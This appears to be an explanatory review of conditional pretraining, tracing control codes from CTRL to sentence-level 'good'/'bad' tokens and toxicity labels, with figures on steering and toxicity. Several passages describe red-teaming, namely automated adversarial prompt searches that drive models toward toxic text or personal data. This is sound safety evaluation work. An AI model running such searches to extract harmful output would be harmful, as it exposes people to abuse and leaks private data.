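# Conditioning language model pretraining on chunk-level tags: how it works and how well it steers

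## How a language model learns from tagged text

Conditional pretraining means training a language model on text labelled with tags. The tags give the text's topic, source, quality, tone or some other property, and the model learns to predict each word from the tags as well as the preceding words. A user can then set a tag to change what the finished model writes, which is called steering. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained an early large example, CTRL, on text that began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. Later methods also tag short stretches of a document, called chunks, and much of the recent interest is in whether a tag still controls the output when the surrounding text conflicts with it.

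### Tokens and prediction

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The set of all possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens. Given any stretch of text, a language model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

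During training the text already exists, so the right answer is always at hand. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. For a whole document these add up:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

The bar means "given". With natural logarithms, a token to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 0.1% adds 6.91. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters, batch by batch, to reduce the sum. The objective is simple, but a model has to learn a lot to do well at it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" requires understanding how to multiply.

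Pretraining is this exercise on a very large body of text, and it takes up nearly all of the training. It produces a base model, which continues documents. Finetuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller and more selective set of text, often conversations, to turn it into an assistant. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens and assembled some 536 million tokens of finetuning data, roughly a thousandth as much. Most methods of control act during finetuning or at inference time, when the trained model is in use. A developer finetunes the model, a user writes instructions into the prompt, or a researcher adds vectors to the model's internal activations. These are all post-hoc steering, because the pretraining had no tags in it.

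### Why a model has to guess its source

A web corpus mixes encyclopedia articles, forum threads, shop pages and fiction, and ordinary pretraining doesn't label them. The probability of the next token depends heavily on the kind of text and on who wrote it, so the model has to infer both from the text itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

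Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this guesswork a formal shape. With "source" standing for the hidden kind of text, it reads:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

The sum runs over all possible sources. Each source has its own distribution over next tokens, weighted by the probability of that source given the context so far.

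Take a corpus with only two sources, and an informal word that has probability 0.001 in encyclopedia text and 0.05 in forum text.

| Situation | Weight on encyclopedia | Weight on forum | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context looks like an encyclopedia | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059 |
| A few forum-like sentences follow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0451 |
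| A tag fixes the source at "encyclopedia" | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |

Between the top row and the middle one, the word becomes almost eight times as likely, although nobody asked for forum language. The odds move from 9 to 1 in favor of the encyclopedia to 9 to 1 in favor of the forum, a factor of 81. By Bayes' rule, four sentences that are each three times as likely in a forum are enough to cause this change, if the sentences are treated as independent. Castillo and colleagues, who use the same equation with Wikipedia and Reddit as the sources, write that the belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". Prompting relies on the same effect. Marks and colleagues describe an early way to make a base model act as an assistant, which puts fourteen sample conversations before the user's question so that a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation.

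A tag specifies the source, so the prediction no longer depends on weights over possible sources. In this example, the word's probability stays at 0.001 no matter how many forum-like sentences come before it.

The equation is an identity of probability theory and describes an ideal predictor. Whether a trained network comes close to it has to be tested. Xie and colleagues generated an artificial corpus in which every document had a hidden concept, trained small networks on it, and found that the networks could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The mixture of hidden concepts in the training data was crucial to that ability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats a model's output as inference over concepts learned in pretraining and evoked by the prompt.

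The weights matter again when a user leaves the tag out, and a model that trained with tags may be worse at estimating them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this on strings from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five successive choices between two sets of rules. They tagged half of the training strings with some or all of the choices. Models trained this way had substantially lower loss when the test strings were tagged, but on untagged strings their average loss hardly differed from that of a model trained without tags. The models did differ greatly on short untagged prompts. Given the first five tokens of a string, the model trained without tags completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with three of the five tags and 0% for one trained with all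 five. Given 25 tokens, the same models scored 82%, 88% and 83%.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the sum over sources. Tags make the prediction within a source easier to learn, but the model gets worse at inferring the source, which hurts its predictions when the context is too short to identify the source. Natural text may reveal its source sooner than these strings do, so the effect may differ in size there. The problem appeared even though half of the training strings had no tags. Some recipes end with a cooldown, a last phase of pretraining on untagged text, so that the model also works without tags.

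### When the tag and the text disagree

A real network may not keep the word's probability at 0.001, because training gives little reward for using the tag once the context reveals the source. Suppose the informal word appears in a forum post. A model that puts 10% on "forum" gives the word a probability of 0.0059, and a tag that raises this to 0.05 lowers the loss by about 2.1. Some paragraphs later, the context has made the source clear and the model puts 99% on "forum" without the tag, so the same tag lowers the loss by only 0.01. Castillo and colleagues prove that an informative tag lowers the best attainable loss averaged over a corpus, but it adds little deep inside a uniform document.

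Tags that contradict their context are rarer still. Tags describe the text, so the training data contains hardly any pages of forum talk tagged "encyclopedia". Two networks could therefore reach the same training loss but behave differently when the tag and context conflict, one following the tag and the other the context. Whether a user can steer against the prompt depends on which behavior the network happened to learn.

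Even a perfect predictor would use the context as well as the tag. An encyclopedia article that quotes a forum thread may keep quoting it, so forum-like sentences under an encyclopedia tag can rightly raise the odds of forum words. The clean figure in the table rests on the assumption that only the source matters.

### One tag per document or one per chunk

How often tags change within a document affects this problem. The example below is a short invented web page about a lighthouse, split into three chunks and shown with both kinds of tagging.

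| Text of the chunk | One tag for the document | One tag per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse at Carrow Point entered service in 1871 and stands 34 metres tall. | travel page | encyclopedic, neutral |
| Honestly the stairs nearly finished me off, but wow, what a view! | (the same tag still applies) | personal comment, enthusiastic |
| From the car park, follow the gravel path for 800 metres and turn left at the gate. | (the same tag still applies) | directions, neutral |

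With one tag per document, the model learns that travel pages contain facts, gushing comments and directions, but not which to expect at a given point, and a user cannot ask for one without the others. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) repeat the tag when a document exceeds one training sequence of 4,096 tokens, but the tag still describes the whole document. With one tag per chunk, the tag can change mid-document. Just before the visitor's comment, the preceding text suggests another dry sentence, but the tag points to something else. Each such boundary helps train the model to follow the tag, but tagging chunks requires far more labels, each based on less text.

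Castillo and colleagues, who tag by chunk, also create disagreement deliberately by splicing the corpus at 15% of the chunk boundaries. They shuffle the continuations so that a chunk from one document can follow text from another, and the context predicts it poorly. In a comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, splicing raised steerability at full strength by 12.2% and left fluency unchanged. Resistance to adversarial prompts was about the same with and without splicing, which the team attributes mainly to all models of that size following instructions poorly.

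### Input, target or rule

A label can be an input to the model, a target for it to predict, or a rule for choosing training data. Fan and colleagues used one quality score in all three roles. The score comes with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and ranges from 0 to 5. It is assigned by a small statistical model trained on 410,000 pages that a larger language model had graded. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score 3 or more, which makes the score a selection rule. In some runs, Fan and colleagues placed the score before the text and excluded it from the loss (loss masking), so it was only an input. In others, they placed it after the text and included it in the loss, which made it a target.

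A label lets a user steer the model only if it is given as input, before the text. A language model reads from left to right, so a label at the end of a document cannot influence the words before it. The model then learns to predict the label from the text, p(label | text), but steering needs p(text | label). Using labels to filter the training data also gives the user no setting to change. Filtering shifts everything the model writes in one direction and removes the examples from which the model could have learned what the rejected kind of text looks like.

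Large training runs combine these roles. Huang and colleagues put a readable string before each example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens the loss covered both the string and the text:

loss = −log p(string) − log p(text | string)

After that they dropped the first term, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use the string and that further training should focus on the text. The same project used quality differently, as a filter. Six automatic scorers sorted web pages into five tiers, and the final recipe kept only the top three.

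### Four tests of steering

A tag is reliable only if the output has the property the tag names, the writing stays good, the tag works in combination with others, and its effect persists when the surrounding text favors the opposite property.

Whether the property appears is the easiest thing to measure, given a classifier or judge and a baseline. *DExperts* (2021) generated 25 continuations per prompt with each model and counted how many a sentiment classifier marked as positive. On neutral web prompts, 50% of the continuations were positive for GPT-2, which was trained without tags, and 62% for CTRL with its code for a five-star review. Part of this modest gain may reflect other differences between the models.

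Evaluations need to measure quality separately because strong control can make the writing much worse. The same experiments included a copy of GPT-2 finetuned on positive film reviews. Its output was positive 80% of the time, but tended to turn every subject to films. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, was 64, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2. Castillo and colleagues have a language model grade each reply from 0 to 2 separately on whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent, and whether it follows the instruction.

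Combining tags gets harder as the number of tags grows. Fan and colleagues used classifiers that sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 possible pairs. A pair can be rare even when both of its tags are common, and a model given a rare pair might produce text that matches one tag but not the other. Testing each tag separately would not reveal this problem.

To test the tags against contrary text, *DExperts* collected 2,500 prompts from which GPT-2 had produced only negative continuations. With the five-star code, only 19% of CTRL's continuations of these prompts were positive. When CTRL was given positive prompts and a one-star code, 79% of its continuations were still positive. *DExperts* attributes this to the code's narrow domain, since CTRL learned it from Amazon reviews and the prompts were general web text. That is plausible because the code was also weak on neutral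 prompts, but the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a general tendency to follow the context over the tag.

Castillo and colleagues make the test harsher by letting an attacker search for words that, when added to the prompt, remove the steered concept from the reply. They count the attack as a success only if the concept is gone and the reply is still usable.

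## 2019 to 2022: codes taken from where a text came from

The easiest tags to obtain are those that come with a text. A review has a star rating, a forum post belongs to a named forum and a web page has an address, so nobody needs to read the text to label it. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL with labels of this kind, which they call control codes.

### How CTRL learned its codes

CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 GB of text. The data included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news articles, web pages, posts from 45 Reddit forums, and smaller sets of translations and quiz questions. Each source had a domain code, such as Books, Reviews or Horror (a forum for scary stories), and there were about 50 of these in all. The loss is the ordinary one with the code c added after the bar:

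loss = −[log p(token 1 | c) + log p(token 2 | token 1, c) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, c) + …]

Even the first token depends on the code, so a user can generate text from a code alone, without a prompt.

The team joined the text into one stream, cut it into sequences of 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another, and put the domain code in front of each sequence. All other codes stayed inside the stream, usually at the start of a document. A Reddit post had "Title:" and "Text:", a review had "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, and a web page had its address.

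Repeating the domain code does not describe each chunk, because a 2,000-token Wikipedia article becomes about eight sequences of 256 tokens that all begin with "Wikipedia". A rating appears only once per review, so when a long review is split in the middle, the second half follows the Reviews code without a rating.

### What the codes could do

The CTRL paper demonstrates the codes with samples. Some use the same prompt with different codes. Others have no prompt, only a code followed by a web address that the team made up.

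| Code | Prompt | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | A knife | A scream, and a spider digging into a woman's foot |
| Reviews | A knife | Praise for sharp kitchen knives, rated 4.0 |
| Relationships | My neighbor is | A complaint about neighbors who have turned unpleasant |
| Legal | My neighbor is | A threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool |
| Links, with an invented CNN address on a US president meeting the British prime minister, dated September 2007 | none | George W. Bush meets Tony Blair |
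| The same address, dated 2014 | none | Barack Obama meets David Cameron |
| The same address, dated 2018 | none | Donald Trump meets Theresa May |

The addresses work because they contain a site, a date and often a few words of the headline, and the model learned how each relates to the text that follows. An address ending in "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story with a CNN address and celebrity gossip with an entertainment site's address. Control over dates was approximate, because Blair had left office three months before the date in the first address.

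Adding a rating to the Reviews code narrowed the output further. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. Some codes also worked in combinations that did not appear in the training data. When the team put an English–German translation template under the code for a diet forum, the model kept alternating between the two languages and stayed on the subject of weight loss. The Translation code alone produced less coherent text, because its training data was single lines in shuffled order.

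### Tracing a text to its source

The same model can run in the other direction and estimate which source a given text resembles. Training gives p(text | code), and Bayes' rule turns it around:

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) × p(code)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The model scores the text once under each domain code, and each score is multiplied by p(code) to rank the sources. Keskar and colleagues first set p(code) to each source's share of the training data, but this favored large sources too heavily, since a source with a thousand times as much text as a small forum got a prior a thousand times higher. They therefore gave all codes the same prior, so the ranking depends only on how well the model predicts the text under each code.

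The most similar source was Project Gutenberg for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, and a legal advice forum for a sentence about a landlord suing for unpaid rent. Small changes to the text could reorder the sources. The top three for "Global warming is a lie" were a forum for simple explanations, the science forum and a forum for unpopular opinions, but with a full stop at the end they were unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. This is probably because the full stop multiplies each source's score by the probability that the sentence ends there, and a flat assertion is more typical of some forums than of others. Keskar and colleagues warn against reading the ranking as a measure of truth, since opposite claims often lead to the same sources.

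### How often the codes worked

The CTRL paper's evidence for control consists mostly of samples, which show that a code can work but not how often it does. The first measurements came from researchers who were comparing CTRL with their own methods or testing its safety.

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) compared CTRL with PPLM, a post-hoc method that leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and adjusts its internal activations at every step, guided by a word list or a small classifier. For each of the five topics (out of seven) that had a matching CTRL code, both models continued 20 neutral openings such as "In summary". Human annotators judged 50% of CTRL's texts to be on topic, against 56% of PPLM's. The six-point gap could be chance, since there were only 100 texts from CTRL, and PPLM had the advantage of picking the best of several attempts. In a separate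 comparison, only about 11% of plain GPT-2's texts were on topic, so CTRL's codes clearly had an effect.

That effect varied widely by topic. With 20 texts per topic, all of CTRL's texts for religion were on topic, but only 50% were for politics, 40% for science, 35% for computers and 25% for law. The score for law may be low because a forum's code makes CTRL imitate what people post there, and a request for legal advice can describe a quarrel with a landlord in everyday words.

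The rating codes did better in the same study. Annotators found the right sentiment in 76.7% of CTRL's texts and 70% of PPLM's, although the CTRL sample was only 30 texts. The prompts, such as "The chicken", could easily begin a review. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used harder prompts, taken from the first lines of book chapters and at least 150 characters long. CTRL struggled to control the tone when continuing these. The team, several of whom had also worked on CTRL, attributed this to CTRL having learned sentiment from Amazon reviews.

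Krause and colleagues had the same trouble with a model of their own. They finetuned it on film reviews with a positive and a negative code, and it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. Their remedy was to apply the Bayes' rule calculation to every candidate for the next token:

p(next token) ∝ p(next token | context) × p(positive | context and next token)^ω

The first factor comes from a larger GPT-2 model without codes. The second comes from comparing the small model's predictions under its two codes, and the exponent ω sets how strongly this comparison affects the result. Film words like "cinematic" are common under both codes, so the comparison hardly changes their probability, but it makes "wonderful" more likely when the target tone is positive. Annotators found the text GPT-2 generated this way both book-like and strongly positive or negative. The small model had evidently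 learned tone from its codes, but generating from a single code also reproduced features of the source, such as film vocabulary.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) was one of two safety studies that tested how well the domain codes steer when the model is also given a prompt. It compared CTRL's Wikipedia code with Links, its code for general web pages, using an automatic toxicity score. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text. The team then generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, which averaged about 12 tokens. These short openings removed most of the Wikipedia code's advantage. After harmless openings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 44% with the Wikipedia code and 50% with Links. After toxic openings, it was 82% and 85%.

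Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) drew the prompts for *BOLD* from Wikipedia instead. They collected 23,679 sentence openings of six to nine words about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. They then ran CTRL on these prompts with its Wikipedia code and with two Reddit codes, Opinion and Thoughts. One of their measures is regard, a classifier's label for whether a text describes the people in it favorably or unfavorably. The table gives regard for prompts about African Americans, and the average ratio of male to female texts for prompts about professions.

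| Source of the text | Positive regard | Negative regard | Male texts per female text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 21.8% | 25.0% | 2.94 |
| CTRL, Opinion code | 12.0% | 34.1% | 1.85 |
| CTRL, Thoughts code | 10.5% | 32.0% | 2.15 |
| Wikipedia itself | 25.4% | 13.8% | 2.29 |

Here the codes still had a visible effect, although every prompt came from an encyclopedia. The Reddit codes also produced more strongly positive and strongly negative text, which Dhamala and colleagues suggest reflects the opinions people post on social media. A user who picks a source for its style therefore gets its attitudes too. The Wikipedia code produced the most male-heavy texts about professions, so it was not the safer choice on every measure.

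### Labels other than the source

Two years before CTRL, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) labelled text sentence by sentence in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*. They split about a million film reviews into 2.77 million sentences and gave each one six labels: theme, sentiment, length, whether a professional critic wrote it, whether it was in a personal voice and whether it was descriptive. They took some labels from the review site and assigned the rest with simple rules. For example, a sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. Their model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, and it received all six labels at every token.

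Ficler and Goldberg measured how much the model relied on each label by giving it false ones. Perplexity on unseen sentences was 24.4 for a model without labels and 23.3 with the correct labels. It rose to 27.5 when they reversed the personal label, but only to 24.3 when they replaced positive sentiment with negative. The sentiment labels were less precise because each sentence got the score of its whole review, so a complaint in a glowing review was labeled positive. Ficler and Goldberg call this a deficiency, and CTRL's domain codes have the same one.

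Generated sentences matched the requested theme 92% to nearly 100% of the time, and every sentence meant to be personal was. These figures overstate how well the model followed the labels, because the checks used the same word lists and pronoun rule that had produced the labels, and covered only the sentences to which the model gave the highest probability. Human judges could tell professional from amateur style in 72% of pairs. In the most informative test, Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model and asked it for that combination. All of the output was personal and 82.4% was about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model that had seen the combination. At least within film reviews, then, a model can follow a combination of labels it did not see in training, with a moderate loss of accuracy. However, each sentence stood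 alone, so there was no earlier text that could conflict with the labels.

A few months before CTRL, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model with up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 120 GB of news. Grover treats an article as five fields (website, date, authors, headline and body) and can generate any field from whichever others the user supplies. For example, it can write an article for a given headline and then invent an author. Supplying all the other fields lowered perplexity on the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

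To teach Grover to write when labels are missing, Zellers and colleagues dropped each field 10% of the time during training, and dropped everything except the body 35% of the time. The artificial-grammar experiments of Higuchi and colleagues suggest that this may not fully solve the problem. Zellers and colleagues also checked whether Grover's text matched its fields. When Grover rewrote propaganda articles, annotators rated the fit between the body and the headline, date and author at 2.64 out of 3, compared with 2.85 for the human-written originals.

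By 2022 the idea had spread to programming. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system with up to 41 billion parameters that solves programming contest problems. It was pretrained on public code in the ordinary way, and the labels were added during finetuning. They appeared above each problem and gave its difficulty rating, tags for useful techniques such as "greedy" or "number theory", the programming language, and whether the solution that followed was correct.

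The tags changed what the model wrote. One problem gives a prime P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when P is divided by each. A program can search for such a pair, but 2 and P − 1 always work because both leave a remainder of 1. In 2,048 samples, the model wrote 29 correct solutions with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force".

Across many problems, however, accurate tags were no better than random ones. Contest sites hide the tags until a contest is over, so AlphaCode drew new random tags for each attempt. With about a thousand attempts per problem and ten submissions, a one-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of the problems this way, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% when every attempt at a problem used the same random tags. The benefit came from varying the tags between attempts, and it was small. At 100,000 attempts, adding tags and ratings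 to the training raised the solve rate from 18.7% to 19.3%, which is within the margin of error.

The correctness label let the model learn from wrong solutions without imitating them, because the user always asks for a correct one. The label and an extra training task of predicting correctness together raised the solve rate at a thousand attempts from 6.8% to 10.6%.

### A list fixed before training

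CTRL has no code for correct, clear or harmless text, because no source in its training data corresponded to any of these qualities. It also lacks codes for two of the seven PPLM topics, military affairs and space. Dathathri and colleagues describe this as a drawback of "fixing control codes upfront". Adding a missing code requires more training, and CTRL's original run took two weeks on 256 processor cores, whereas PPLM needs only a new list of words to add a topic.

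Web addresses were a partial solution, since users can invent as many as they like, and researchers returned to them in 2025. Keskar and colleagues proposed more specific codes, such as addresses that point to one section of a Wikipedia article, or codes for a book's author, title and chapter. These would come closer to describing a single passage, but its tone and quality would still have to be guessed from its location.

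Labelling quality directly requires someone or something to judge the text. Gehman and colleagues used the toxicity classifier for this in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, marking a random sample of them as toxic or non-toxic, and then put the non-toxic marker before each prompt. The chance of at least one toxic continuation after a harmless opening fell only from 48% to 44%. Further training on non-toxic documents alone cut it to 23%. They added the markers after GPT-2 had finished pretraining, so the experiment did not test the effect of using them from the start of pretraining. Researchers tested that in 2023 by labelling every sentence.

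## 2023: labelling each sentence as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) inserted a quality label, "good" or "bad", for almost every sentence in the training text from the start of pretraining. Two labels give a user far less choice than CTRL's source codes, but a program can compute them for any text, wherever it came from.

### From a sentence to a control token

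The team ran the method separately for three properties: toxic language, personal data, and breaches of PEP 8, the style guide for the Python programming language. They split each document into chunks, which were sentences in ordinary text and single lines in code, and used a program to score every chunk. For toxicity, a small classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a chunk was toxic. Detoxify was trained on online comments, so it suits single sentences better than long documents. For personal data, Scrubadub counted phone numbers, email addresses, names and similar items per character. For code, a style checker counted violations per character.

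Next, the program compares the score with a threshold and inserts a control token before the chunk, "good" if it passes and "bad" if it fails. The thresholds were strict. A toxicity probability above 0.00056 made a sentence bad, and so did a single item of personal data. Scrubadub also flags the names of people, places and organizations, so "Napoleon died on Saint Helena" would be a bad sentence under that rule. An invented example for toxicity looks like this:

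| Token inserted | Sentence |
|---|---|
| good | The ferry leaves at nine. |
| bad | The man at the ticket office is a complete idiot. |
| good | A return ticket costs eight pounds. |

The model trains on the whole stream, including the bad sentences and the tokens themselves:

loss = −Σ [log p(tag | everything before it) + log p(chunk | its tag, everything before it)]

The sum runs over the chunks of a document. To generate text, a user starts with the "good" token and samples from there. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging chunks worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, but they give no figures. They also left 1% of the chunks untagged, which made the model slightly better at predicting text without tags.

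### Blocking the tokens

The first term of the loss teaches the model to predict tags. In the training data a new tag follows nearly every sentence, so the finished model tends to write one whenever it reaches the end of a sentence. Without any intervention it would choose each tag from the text so far and then write the next sentence under it, which is known as self-conditioning. The next sentence would then have this probability:

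p(sentence | text) = p(good | text) × p(sentence | good, text) + p(bad | text) × p(sentence | bad, text)

For an ideal predictor, this sum equals the probability that a model without tags would give the same sentence. The "good" token at the start would therefore directly control only the first sentence. After an insulting prompt, the model could generate the "bad" token itself and continue in the same tone.

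The remedy is to set the probability of the "bad" token to zero before each draw. In the code experiments, the model could still write "good" before each new line, and the team deleted these tokens afterwards. For toxicity and personal data, the team blocked both tokens, so the model had to write every sentence after the first without a new tag, although only 1% of the training chunks lacked one. Blocking stops the model from switching to "bad" but leaves every ordinary word available, so it can still write an insult under "good".

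### Other uses of the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared the tags with four other ways of using the scores. In the table, R is the reward, which is the negative of the score, so clean text has a reward of 0 and worse text has a negative reward. The settings α and β control how strongly the scores count.

| Objective | Loss | Effect on bad text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −log p(chunk) | The model learns it like any other text |
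| Tags | −log p(tag) − log p(chunk given tag) | The model learns it under the "bad" token |
| Filtering | −log p(chunk), only for documents with a high enough average reward | Whole documents disappear |
| Unlikelihood | −log p(chunk) if good, −α Σ log(1 − p(token)) if bad | Every token in it becomes less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(R/β) × log p(chunk) | It counts for less |
| Advantage-weighted regression | −Σ exp((R − V)/β) × log p(token), plus a term for learning V | It counts for less if it is worse than expected |

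V is the model's running estimate of the reward that the chunk will get. Filtering repeats the remaining documents until the model has seen as many tokens as models trained with the other methods. It judges a document by its average score, but the toxicity threshold was so strict (0.00078) that one clear insult was usually enough to remove a whole article. Unlikelihood lowers the probability of every word in a bad sentence, including harmless ones such as "the" and "of". Reward weighting was mild at β = 1, the setting chosen for toxicity. A clean sentence has a weight of 1 and a certainly toxic one has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate the worst sentences.

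Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the tags as an application of Bayes' rule:

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text)

With a fixed threshold, the last factor is 1 for good text and 0 for bad text, so an ideal model under the "good" token would write like a corpus with every bad sentence deleted. If tags work better than deletion, the benefit must come from what the network learns during training, for example from having more text or seeing how a good sentence can follow a bad one.

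### Results without a prompt

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a general text collection, for the toxicity and personal data experiments, and from 1.5 million Python files for the code experiments. The team drew 4,096 short, unprompted samples from each model and scored them with the same detectors that had labelled the training data.

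The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with tags, about a thirteenth as high. The score with tags was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further. Because Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the output, the result shows that the model learned what Detoxify classifies as toxic, including its mistakes.

As a rough measure of general ability, the team estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on text that GPT-3 had written:

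distance = average of log [p(text under GPT-3) / p(text under the small model)]

For code they used Codex, a model trained on programs. On toxicity, the tagged model had both the lowest score and the smallest distance of the methods that used feedback. On the other two tasks, no other feedback method beat the tagged model on both measures. Filtering produced fewer style violations in code than tagging, but it had the largest distance on both code and personal data. The two weighted losses reduced unwanted text only slightly.

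Tagging only slightly lowered performance on language tasks. After the team finetuned the toxicity models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, the standard model averaged 72.1, the tagged one 71.4 and the filtered one 71.0. The model trained with reward-weighted regression averaged 58.2. The tagged model's samples were somewhat less varied than the standard model's.

Tagging worked least well for code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the tagged model did worse than the standard one, and filtering and both weighted losses matched or beat the tagged model. One possible reason is that the team kept the model from generating either the "good" or the "bad" token in this test, although it had trained with a token before nearly every line. Neat style is also a poor indicator of whether a program works.

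### Prompts that pull the other way

To test the tags against hostile prompts, the team used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that would bring out the unwanted behavior. The search started from a pool of prompts. The model being tested wrote 512 continuations of every prompt, and their average score became the prompt's score. The program then drew four prompts, favoring those with high scores, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 new ones. Each search repeated this for ten rounds, and the team ran ten searches per model and task.

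The "good" token came before the prompt, so insults were often labelled as good text. Despite this conflict between tag and context, the tagged model's average score over the pool after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the standard model's on toxicity and personal data. Filtering was also among the most robust methods. Unlikelihood was the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. Scores for every method were still rising in the tenth round, so a longer search would have raised them further.

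The single worst prompts give a less favorable picture:

| Task | Worst prompt, standard model | Worst prompt, tagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The scores in different rows are on different scales. The prompt that drew the most personal data from the tagged model was a list of five numbered email addresses. An obvious continuation is a sixth address, and the "good" token did not prevent the model from writing more personal data. The figures for code are harder to interpret because the team scored the prompt together with the reply. A badly formatted prompt therefore raises the score whatever the model writes.

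### Tags from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing feedback only later in training. They trained models the standard way on half or 90% of the data, then used one of the five feedback objectives for the rest. For personal data, the table compares the best of these runs with tagging from the start.

| Training | Tokens trained with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
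| Tags throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Standard for the first half, then feedback | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Standard for the first 90%, then feedback | About 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last row, and Korbak repeats this figure in the thesis. It must be a mistake, since 3.3 billion is the entire training set. The description of the setup gives 300 million, and the graphs give 330 million, which is a tenth of the data. The paper also describes tagging from the start as two to three times as effective as the shortest finetuning, but these scores differ by a factor of 1.8.

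The advantage of starting early is probably real, because 330 million tokens is already a generous amount of finetuning. It is 10% of the training budget, compared with the typical 0.1% to 1.6% that the paper cites. The difference was larger under attack. On personal data, adversarial search took ten rounds to bring the model trained with tags throughout to the score that a finetuned model had after one. But a model that is first trained on the two tokens during finetuning has to learn them from scratch. When finetuned with tags, its scores and general ability both got worse for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shortest run. The comparison also omits reinforcement learning, a standard way of using human feedback that trains a model on its own outputs. The team tried it but could not get competitive results.

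Models with 124 million parameters are too small to act as assistants, so the experiments could not test whether a "good" token would still prevent bad text when a user asks for it. They also covered only one property at a time, each detectable in a single sentence by a program that needs little compute. They did not show whether a tag for something subtler, such as dishonesty, would work as well, or whether several tags would work together.

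### Larger models with fewer labels

Two other projects from 2023 trained larger models with toxicity labels and left much of the data unlabelled. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models with 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, the largest on about 300 billion tokens. They split documents into samples of 2,000 tokens, so each label covers much more text than a sentence. An automatic classifier called Perspective rated each sample's toxicity from 0 to 1. They labelled most samples rated 0.5 or higher as toxic and many rated below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left those in between unlabelled.

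The label was either a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", or a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The team put the non-toxic label before the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and again measured the chance of at least one toxic continuation. The table gives the average fall in that chance compared with standard training, over four combinations of model size and data.

| Method | Samples with a label | Fall in the chance of toxic text |
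|---|---|---|
| Replacing toxic samples with other text | None | 17% |
| Number as label | 21% | 54% |
| Sentence as label | 35% | 61% |

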